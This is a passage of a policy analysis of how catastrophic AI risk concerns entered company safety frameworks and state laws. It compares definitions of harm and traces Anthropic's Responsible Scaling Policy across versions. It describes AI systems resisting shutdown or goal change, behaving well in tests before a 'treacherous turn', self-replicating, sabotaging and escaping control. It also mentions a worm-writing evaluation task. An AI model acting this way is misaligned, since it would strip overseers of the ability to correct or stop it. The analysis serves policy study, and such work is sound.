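# How catastrophic AI risk was translated into corporate and government policy language, and which commitments survived

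## What the early warnings asked for, and the documents that took them up

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems publish rules for handling the gravest dangers of their own models, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Governments have added declarations and, more recently, laws. The worry behind these documents is older. For years before 2023, a fairly small circle of philosophers and computer scientists had argued explicitly that advanced AI could kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say over their own future. Companies and governments mostly write about thresholds, safeguards and severe harm instead. How much of the warning survived this change of vocabulary depends on what the early writers wanted, and they were less precise about that than one might expect.

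### Why a capable system might resist correction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) would limit the term to extinction, because that is what most people who argue about AI have in mind. They also note that believers and critics alike use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. This causes problems when a company policy uses "catastrophic", because a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether the company means the end of humanity or a very bad industrial accident.

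Arguments that AI could cause human extinction usually involve one of two scenarios. In the first, people use AI to do the damage, for example by designing a pathogen with a model. In the second, the AI system does the damage by pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend, a condition called misalignment. The feared end point of misalignment is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

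People are bad at specifying what they want a system to do, so a capable system may well end up with an aim that is slightly or badly off. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. If the system's operators notice the problem, they can try to switch it off or change its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, explained why the system might have reason to resist both, which is how misalignment could lead to loss of control. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on existing. It is also more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to block changes to it. Both reasons hold for almost any goal, including the deliberately silly ones Bostrom used as examples, such as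 counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The argument doesn't assume that the system is malicious or conscious, and by intelligence Bostrom meant only something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

If the system also plans better than its operators, its resistance succeeds and they lose control. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, this last step depends on the system rapidly improving itself until it far exceeds human ability, which is the most speculative part of the argument. The part about goals is better supported. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose, and found a bias towards preserving those desires, though this does not show that any particular system will resist its operators.

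Many people never accepted these warnings. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru regard talk of extinction as a diversion from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues examined one part of that criticism, the claim that such talk drives hype and investment. They found no evidence for it and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the hype and investment.

### From worry to demands

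Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a wide audience and added two ideas that matter for policy, one of which he called the treacherous turn. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, researchers test a new system in a closed environment. It behaves well, and its behaviour improves as it gets smarter. They release it and disaster follows, because a system with bad aims and good judgement may behave well while it is weak. If Bostrom is right, good test results on a weak system are poor evidence about how a strong one will behave, which is a problem for company policies that rely heavily on tests.

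The other idea is the race dynamic, in which every team has a reason to trade safety for speed because the first to finish stands to gain a great deal. *Superintelligence 28*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, reports that Bostrom's remedy was early collaboration under a "common good principle", which holds that whoever develops superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity.

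His practical advice was less substantial. The summary of the last chapter in *Superintelligence 29* lists strategic analysis, a capable base of supporters and donors, technical safety research and "best practices" among researchers. It also includes a dissent from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, who compared work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, addressed governments, but their "policy desiderata" were considerations that deserve extra weight, so no one could show that a company had broken one.

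In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. The conference produced the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people signed. Many of them concern matters such as privacy and shared prosperity, but a handful deal with the worst case. These state that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that highly autonomous systems should have goals people can count on to match human values, that existential risks call for planning in proportion to their expected impact, and that self-improving systems call for "strict safety and control measures". The last principle is Bostrom's common good principle, almost word for word. Few of the 23 assign a task to anyone in particular, and the safety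 principle has a loophole, since systems should be verifiably safe only "where applicable and feasible".

The first text with a recognisable promise in it was OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018. It set out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

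This is an unusual promise for a company to put in writing, but it leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The Charter names no outside judge of which projects count as value-aligned or when one has come close to building AGI, and it leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, describing it as a promise to help others advance safety instead of racing them.

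OpenAI's later statement also said that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, a remark critics soon used against the company. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a Future of Life Institute open letter of 22 March 2023 with more than 31,000 signatures, replied, "We agree. That point is now." The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Developers should build powerful systems only once they had good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks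 manageable, and the bigger the possible effects, the more confidence they would need.

The signatories also wanted systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which echoes the standard of proof in criminal trials. A footnote cites as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but those set a much lower standard, that systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". So even the strictest of the early texts leaves it unclear how much proof would have been enough.

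The shortest warning came two months later. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, announced a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field. According to TechSpot, they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement didn't commit them to any specific action, and all three signed it before any of their companies had published a policy on extinction risk.

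The organisers kept the statement short because, as they explained in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already listed that difficulty as a risk in itself. They feared that society might fail to deal with the danger because it could not discuss it properly. Too many false alarms could make the subject look hysterical, it could become a party-political issue, worries about leaking dangerous information could silence researchers, and the whole topic could seem like science fiction. If people need to speak plainly about extinction in order to prevent it, a later policy that avoids the word does some harm, but calmer language might also reduce the alarmism that Critch and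 Krueger warned about.

### Six demands

One can draw six demands about survival and control from these texts. Another reader might list them differently, for instance by adding the fair sharing of AI's benefits, which appears in both the Asilomar Principles and the Charter.

1. Name extinction or loss of control as the harm. The extinction statement consists of little else. The signatories of the pause letter asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and the word "existential" appears in the Asilomar Principles. OpenAI's Charter is vaguer, with a pledge to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity".

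2. Treat the system's own aims as a danger. This is Bostrom's demand above all, and the Asilomar principles on goals and on self-improving systems take it up. The extinction statement leaves the cause of extinction open, which probably made it easier to sign.

3. Stop if safety cannot be shown. The demand rests mainly on the pause letter. There is a stop in the Charter as well, but what sets it off is a rival's success, and OpenAI's own failure to show safety would not.

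4. Put the burden of proof on the developer. Here again the pause letter is the main support, with its talk of justified confidence and reasonable doubt. Bostrom's treacherous turn supplies the reason for asking so much: a record of good behaviour does not settle the matter.

5. Have outsiders check. Only the signatories of the pause letter asked for this outright, though they could quote OpenAI half agreeing with them.

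6. Avoid a race. This has the broadest support. Bostrom, the Asilomar participants, OpenAI and the signatories of the pause letter all wanted it.

The pause letter provides most of the basis for expecting developers to stop, to prove safety or to give outsiders access. The three company heads signed the extinction statement, which contains none of those demands. A company can therefore fall well short of the six demands without breaking its word.

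The early texts also contain little that a company could put into practice. Apart from the six-month pause and the Charter's two-year trigger, they include almost no numbers. They set no test for dangerous abilities and no standard for protecting a model from theft. The people who turned them into company rules had to invent a lot, so they could add duties as well as drop them.

### The new vocabulary

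The terms that now dominate the subject arrived within about a year.

- "Frontier AI", by mid-2023. Who used the phrase first is hard to establish. It means the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and it was current by July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.
- "Responsible scaling", September 2023. Anthropic gives 19 September as the date of its policy in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*. The idea came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and now goes by the name METR. Anthropic credited the group with originating the framework, although the group's own public definition, in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), came out a week after the company's policy.
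- "Preparedness", late 2023, from OpenAI.
- "Frontier safety", May 2024, from Google DeepMind.

"Frontier safety policy" serves here as the general name for all such company rules, whatever their owners call them.

METR defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to go on without better ones. The group thought wide adoption would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and described them as a first step.

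Such a policy works through if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will first have Y in place". For example, a company might fear that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It promises that if tests show the model can do this, then before release it will have filters that block such requests and enough security to stop thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The ability to help the amateur is the capability threshold, and the filters and security are the safeguards.

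If the tests come back positive before the filters are ready, a strict policy commits the company to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards exist. Anthropic made such a pause commitment in 2023, promising to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures.

*RSPs are pauses done right* defends the approach, which does resemble what the pause letter proposed. The letter's signatories wanted everyone to stop until developers could show that their systems were safe. An if-then commitment instead lets a developer continue until a test shows that a system is dangerous, so much depends on the quality of the test.

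### Two baselines and four verdicts

Whether a policy has become weaker depends on what it is compared with. One baseline is the six demands from the early warnings, and the other is what each company promised in the first version of its own policy. The first baseline includes nothing after May 2023, and campaigners have since asked for more. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

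Comparing a policy with the early warnings can give the opposite answer to comparing it with the company's own first version. Suppose a company's first policy promised to let employees report breaches anonymously. None of the early warnings mentions this, so the promise goes beyond their six demands. If the company deleted it two years later, the policy would have lost a commitment from its first version but would still meet as many of the six demands as before.

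This report classifies each duty as kept, softened, dropped or added. A duty is kept if the same duty is still in force. It is softened if a condition, new discretion or vagueness weakens it, as when "we will pause" becomes "we may pause", or when the company adds a competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards or make them depend on what rival developers do. It is dropped if it is no longer there, and added if it was not in the baseline.

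Deciding whether OpenAI kept, softened or dropped its promise to stop competing takes judgement. In April 2026 the company's chief executive set out a new list of principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the list with the Charter, found no mention of stepping aside for a safer rival, and took the promise to be over. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment or safety problems "before proceeding further". He does not specify what would trigger this or promise to help anyone else win. But OpenAI kept the Charter on its website, with the clause intact, after the new principles appeared. "Softened" fits best, because the promise is still in the Charter but missing from the newer principles, and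 an outsider can no longer tell whether OpenAI considers itself bound.

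## How each document defines the harm it is meant to prevent

A frontier safety policy usually defines the harm the company wants to prevent, often in a footnote near the front. The first of the six demands was to name extinction or loss of control as the harm, so these definitions are the place to check whether anyone did. A definition shows which disasters a company or legislature has put under its rules, but not how hard it works to prevent them or how it behaves. Anthropic's current definition describes a graver harm than OpenAI's or Google's, yet in the same document Anthropic explains that it cannot commit on its own to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry.

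### The definitions side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are successive versions of one policy. In May 2026, the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, can be compared with version 3.4, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the April 2026 edition of the policy that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, introduced in 2024.

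The European Union's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025, and New York's RAISE Act also define the harm. Legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely.

| Text | Term | What counts | "Existential" or "extinction"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Devastation on a large scale, such as deaths in the thousands or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it | Neither, in the definition |
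| OpenAI, December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm to or death of many people | "Existential", in the definition |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Neither, in the definition or the capability thresholds |
| Google, April 2026 | Severe harm | No definition and no number | Neither, anywhere |
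| OpenAI, May 2026 | Systemic risk | Foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident | Neither, in the definition or the risk tiers |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | The most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | "Existential" once, in the definition; "extinction" nowhere |
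| European Union, 2024 | Systemic risk | Risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale | Neither, in the definition |
| California, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Neither, in the definition |
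| New York, as amended in 2026 | Catastrophic risk | The same floors as California | Neither, in the definition |

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their definitions in opposite directions. In 2023 OpenAI included existential risk by name without defining it. In 2025 it changed "many" deaths to thousands, removed the reference to existential risk, and kept the same damage figure. OpenAI said it set the threshold so high because the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. The early writers wanted much the same thing, although they would hardly have set the threshold at thousands of deaths. Elsewhere in the 2025 text, OpenAI mentions larger dangers, including a new pathogen that could kill millions and self-improving AI that could escape human control.

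OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk gave numerical examples. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that some catastrophes could be much worse than these examples, but excluded damage that comes about through broad social processes in which AI plays only an indirect part. The glossary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had no entry for catastrophic risk. By July 2026, Anthropic had a definition that contained no numbers and did not require the damage to be direct. It also declined to adopt any statutory definition and left the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents.

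Anthropic describes its 2026 wording as the "plain meaning" of catastrophic risk, which is a little odd because people routinely call a flood or a bridge collapse catastrophic. But the footnote does make existential threats central to the definition, whereas in the 2023 version Anthropic only hinted at something worse than its examples.

The 2023 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy touched on human extinction by requiring a usage policy restricting content that could cause "severe risks to the continued existence of humankind". The rule covered what customers might do with existing models and was listed among routine measures such as channels for reporting bugs. Version 3.4 no longer contains the phrase.

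Of the three companies, Google defines the harm least clearly. Its framework depends on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe" and a glossary of some two dozen terms, which does not define "severe". An outsider therefore cannot tell where one tier ends and the other begins, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

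Legislators in California and New York set much lower minimum levels of harm than the companies had, with a dollar threshold at least 200 times smaller than "hundreds of billions". Their definitions also cover only incidents in which a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The EU's definition sets no minimum level of harm.

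OpenAI now uses two standards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts California's figures but leaves out serious injuries, which the statute counts along with deaths. OpenAI notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and when the new document came out, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. So when OpenAI states that a model poses no unacceptable risk of severe harm, readers need to know which document's definition it is using.

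### Three imagined events

The following examples show how the definitions differ. In each one, a developer foresees an outcome before it releases a model and has to decide whether its definition covers that outcome.

- The plant attack. An AI agent working without supervision breaks into the control system of a chemical plant. The explosion kills 60 people and does $2 billion of damage.
- The outbreak. Someone with basic training in biology uses a model to produce a known pathogen, and 5,000 people die.
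- The loss of control. AI systems run most of a country's government and industry, and people find that they can no longer correct them or shut them down, now or ever. Nobody dies as a result and nothing breaks, at least at first.

| Definition | Plant attack | Outbreak | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | No | Yes | Only if it leads to devastation later |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Arguable | Yes | Yes, if "existential" includes disempowerment |
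| OpenAI, 2025 | No | Yes | Only if it leads to mass death, injury or damage later |
| Google, 2026 | Unclear | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a named category |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| European Union | Probably, if it affects the EU | Yes, if it affects the EU | Probably, if it affects the EU |
| California and New York | Yes | Yes | Only if it leads to deaths, injuries or damage later |

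Several of these answers are judgement calls. Whether the plant attack meets OpenAI's 2023 definition depends on whether 60 people count as "many". The loss of control qualifies if OpenAI meant existential risk in the broad sense, but not if it meant only extinction, since everyone survives.

The most surprising result is that Anthropic's definition might not cover the outbreak. Five thousand deaths would not threaten humanity's existence, and they might not destabilise any global system. The company with the gravest definition is therefore the only one whose wording leaves real doubt about whether it covers an attack deadlier than those of 11 September 2001. In practice, Anthropic's policy would still cover the outbreak, because it has a separate threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make biological weapons capable of "catastrophic damages". The policy specifies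 how severe that damage must be only for novel weapons, which must be able to cause something on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

Google's position on loss of control is unclear for a different reason. It doesn't explain whether a permanent loss of control would be severe in itself, or only because of what the systems did next. Google has a capability level for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that it cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control", but it put this level in the lower tier, for harm that is significant but not severe. It expects misalignment to reach a severe scale only at higher levels, where models greatly speed up or automate AI research.

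### Did the wording shrink the subject?

Three years after the companies' heads signed a statement about extinction, only one of the three current company policies uses the word "existential" in its definition of harm. Even so, extinction itself mostly stayed within the policies' scope.

Every definition with a numerical minimum covers both the outbreak and human extinction, though extinction would kill more than a million times as many people. Low minimums also cover events that the early warnings did not call for preventing. California's definition, for example, includes the attack on the chemical plant, though people did not sign the extinction statement out of concern about chemical plants.

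Numerical thresholds are also easier to check. After a disaster, investigators can count the deaths and add up the losses, and a company would struggle to dispute that 60 deaths passed a threshold of 50. It would have more room to dispute whether the harm was "severe," Google's term, or a "fundamental destabilization," Anthropic's. Numbers help less before a disaster, when the developer has to estimate whether its model could contribute to one, because a precise threshold doesn't make that estimate more precise.

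But a floor doesn't distinguish extinction from harms the world would recover from, such as the outbreak. Bostrom and others treat existential risks as a separate category because they are permanent. The definitions keep little of this concern with permanence, but it appears in the surrounding text. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could, through sabotage, make a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. OpenAI applies five tests before it tracks a danger most closely, and one is that the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The other four require the harm to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021.

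OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion, and its top level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI called this "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying that such risks did not fit its criteria or its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that many of the problems call for a response from society, but thought that this did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. His objection has some force, because a model that could control governments would be a plausible route to disempowerment, even if it killed no one.

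The case that definitions of harm have narrowed is strongest for disempowerment. The early warnings treated a future in which people survive but have no say as a disaster in itself. OpenAI's 2025 definition and those of California and New York count only deaths, injuries and financial or property damage as the disaster, and treat loss of control as a possible cause. California's SB 53 explicitly lists a model's escape from control among the kinds of incident that can cause this harm.

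A defender of these definitions could argue that the distinction makes little practical difference. People fear losing control of AI mainly because of what the systems might then do, so a developer that seriously tries to prevent mass death will have to prevent loss of control too. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives this argument some support, since it tracks self-improvement partly because of the danger to human control. The argument works well if loss of control leads quickly to violence, but less well if the systems keep everyone fed and comfortable, because without deaths the event would never reach the definitions' threshold. The rule that the damage must come from a single incident creates a similar gap, since people might give up control over twenty years through thousands of small decisions, with no one incident that qualifies.

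"Loss of control" has become a broader term. In its 2026 governance document, OpenAI uses it for the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to what the early writers feared. But OpenAI also uses it for autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent that steals money and is switched off the same afternoon could fall into the same category as one that nobody can ever switch off. OpenAI does separate such cases into tiers by capability, the highest of which covers a model that can evade human control without reliable detection and acquire resources against active resistance. But it calls these tiers exploratory, except for the part on self-improvement.

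OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to Bostrom's uncooperative agent in a category called autonomous replication and adaptation, which the company studies but does not fully track. The category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources to keep itself going, but only if it also commits illegal acts that together amount to severe harm.

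## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy was the first of its kind, and the company has kept the old versions online, so readers can compare their wording. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and seems to have published no others by early December. The first version centred on a promise to stop, which Anthropic removed in February 2026. The policy now relies mostly on published goals and reports, and on a few promises that depend on what rivals do.

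### Version 1.0: safety levels and a promise to stop

Anthropic modelled its 2023 policy loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a degree of danger with a set of precautions.

| Level | Models | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly harmless ones, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as weapons information too unreliable to use. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic thieves, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
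| ASL-3 | Models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of being able to replicate on their own | Security that attackers without state backing are unlikely to defeat. Before release, expert testers must try and fail to get catastrophic help from the model |
| ASL-4 | Undefined, but Anthropic promised to define the warning signs before it first trained an ASL-3 model | Undefined |

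Anthropic distinguished the danger of using a model from the danger of merely having one, which might be stolen or escape. Some precautions therefore had to be ready before training went any further, and others before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model.

The policy required Anthropic "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its precautions. Scaling meant any broad increase in ability, so the commitment covered gains from better algorithms as well as from more computing power. In a document for the British government that autumn, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

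A pause of this kind works only if the developer notices a dangerous ability before the model fully has it. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It would also test every three months to catch improvements made after training. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. If a model fell just short of triggering a warning, its effective compute could then increase fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level.

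To test for autonomy, Anthropic proposed tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. One task was to write a worm that would spread a language-model agent across poorly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks was enough to trigger the warning.

If that happened before the ASL-3 precautions were ready, training had to stop while Anthropic checked whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed it, staff had to lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

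The policy made little allowance for what rivals did. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, it would judge its models as if other companies' language models did not exist. If a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

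### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: more judgement, fewer fixed rules

In October 2024 Anthropic redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards and began describing the dangerous abilities separately, as Capability Thresholds. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones.

At the same time, Anthropic published a list of its failures to follow version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and Anthropic had not designed the tests in one domain to provide the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal in each case, which is plausible. But version 2.0 allowed a longer interval between tests and had no fixed margin, so the company dealt with two of its failures partly by relaxing the rules it had broken.

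Another change made the policy stricter. Version 1.0 let Anthropic continue until a test gave warning, but version 2.0 required it to make an affirmative case, backed by evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. If Anthropic could not do so, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. This was probably the closest the policy has come to putting the burden of proof on the developer.

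The commitment to pause survived, but with more flexibility. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, executives could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic replaced its promise to plan its finances for a pause with commitments to run exercises and "set expectations with internal stakeholders".

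A footnote in version 2.0 also introduced the policy's first broad competitor clause. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would then add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This was a much lower bar than the 2023 exception, which had required something like a rogue state and an imminent global catastrophe.

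Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the existing threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the upper threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so fitting two years of progress into one would mean roughly thousandfold growth (35 times 35).

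The same update ended the duty to define the next level before reaching the current one. Anthropic explained, reasonably, that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. It still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. But under the 2025 rule, outsiders might get very little notice of what Anthropic would require of itself, whereas the 2023 rule had given them a whole level's notice.

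Version 2.2, released in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, changed a single footnote about which thieves the security had to stop. Anthropic had previously exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that group. The new footnote exempted sophisticated insiders in general and defined them by access instead of skill, as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

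Anthropic argued that someone who wanted a weapon would more likely trick the model into helping than steal the model, and that few employees were in a position to steal it. This argument makes sense for the weapons threshold, where the danger comes from large numbers of users. Still, it is awkward for a company to lower a security standard around the time it first has to meet it.

### Version 3.0: how the current policy works

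In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Its stated reason, which is still disputed, was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that stops alone may let careless ones take the lead.

The new policy opens with a table of four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. Another lists its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

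For known weapons, Anthropic's plans for itself are close to its recommendations for developers, and it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The two differ most on automated research, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic plans to research unconventional forms of security, keep central records of all critical development work, attack its own safeguards more aggressively to test them, and regularly assess how its models tend to behave. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still be unable to make that argument.

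#### Roadmaps

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals "are not hard commitments", but Anthropic has to report whether it meets them. The company also says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it is failing to meet it.

Some of the goals are quite specific. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, but missing it would have been embarrassing. In October Anthropic also added to the Roadmap a plan for a policy framework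 on the speed of AI development itself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

#### Risk Reports

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models, and on internal ones if they add significant risk. The report must cover the threats the company considered, the models' capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and why. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

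The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If they rely heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, which holds that Anthropic adds little to a danger its rivals already pose, they need further approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults about changes to the policy.

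Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and can publish their criticisms. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their review may arrive after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier.

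#### Promises that depend on competitors

Firm promises to delay now appear only in Appendix A, which describes three scenarios.

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
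- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make that same argument. It will delay as long as it needs to match them.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Suppose instead that Anthropic and three competitors are about equally advanced, and one competitor is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe, so neither promise to delay applies and the policy leaves Anthropic free to continue. Bostrom and the signatories of the pause letter were worried about this kind of race.

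Anthropic also dropped some smaller duties in the rewrite, including the exercises for pausing training and a promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. It expanded others. For example, staff can still report breaches anonymously, as Anthropic first promised in 2023, and can now choose to report to someone other than the officer who runs the policy.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

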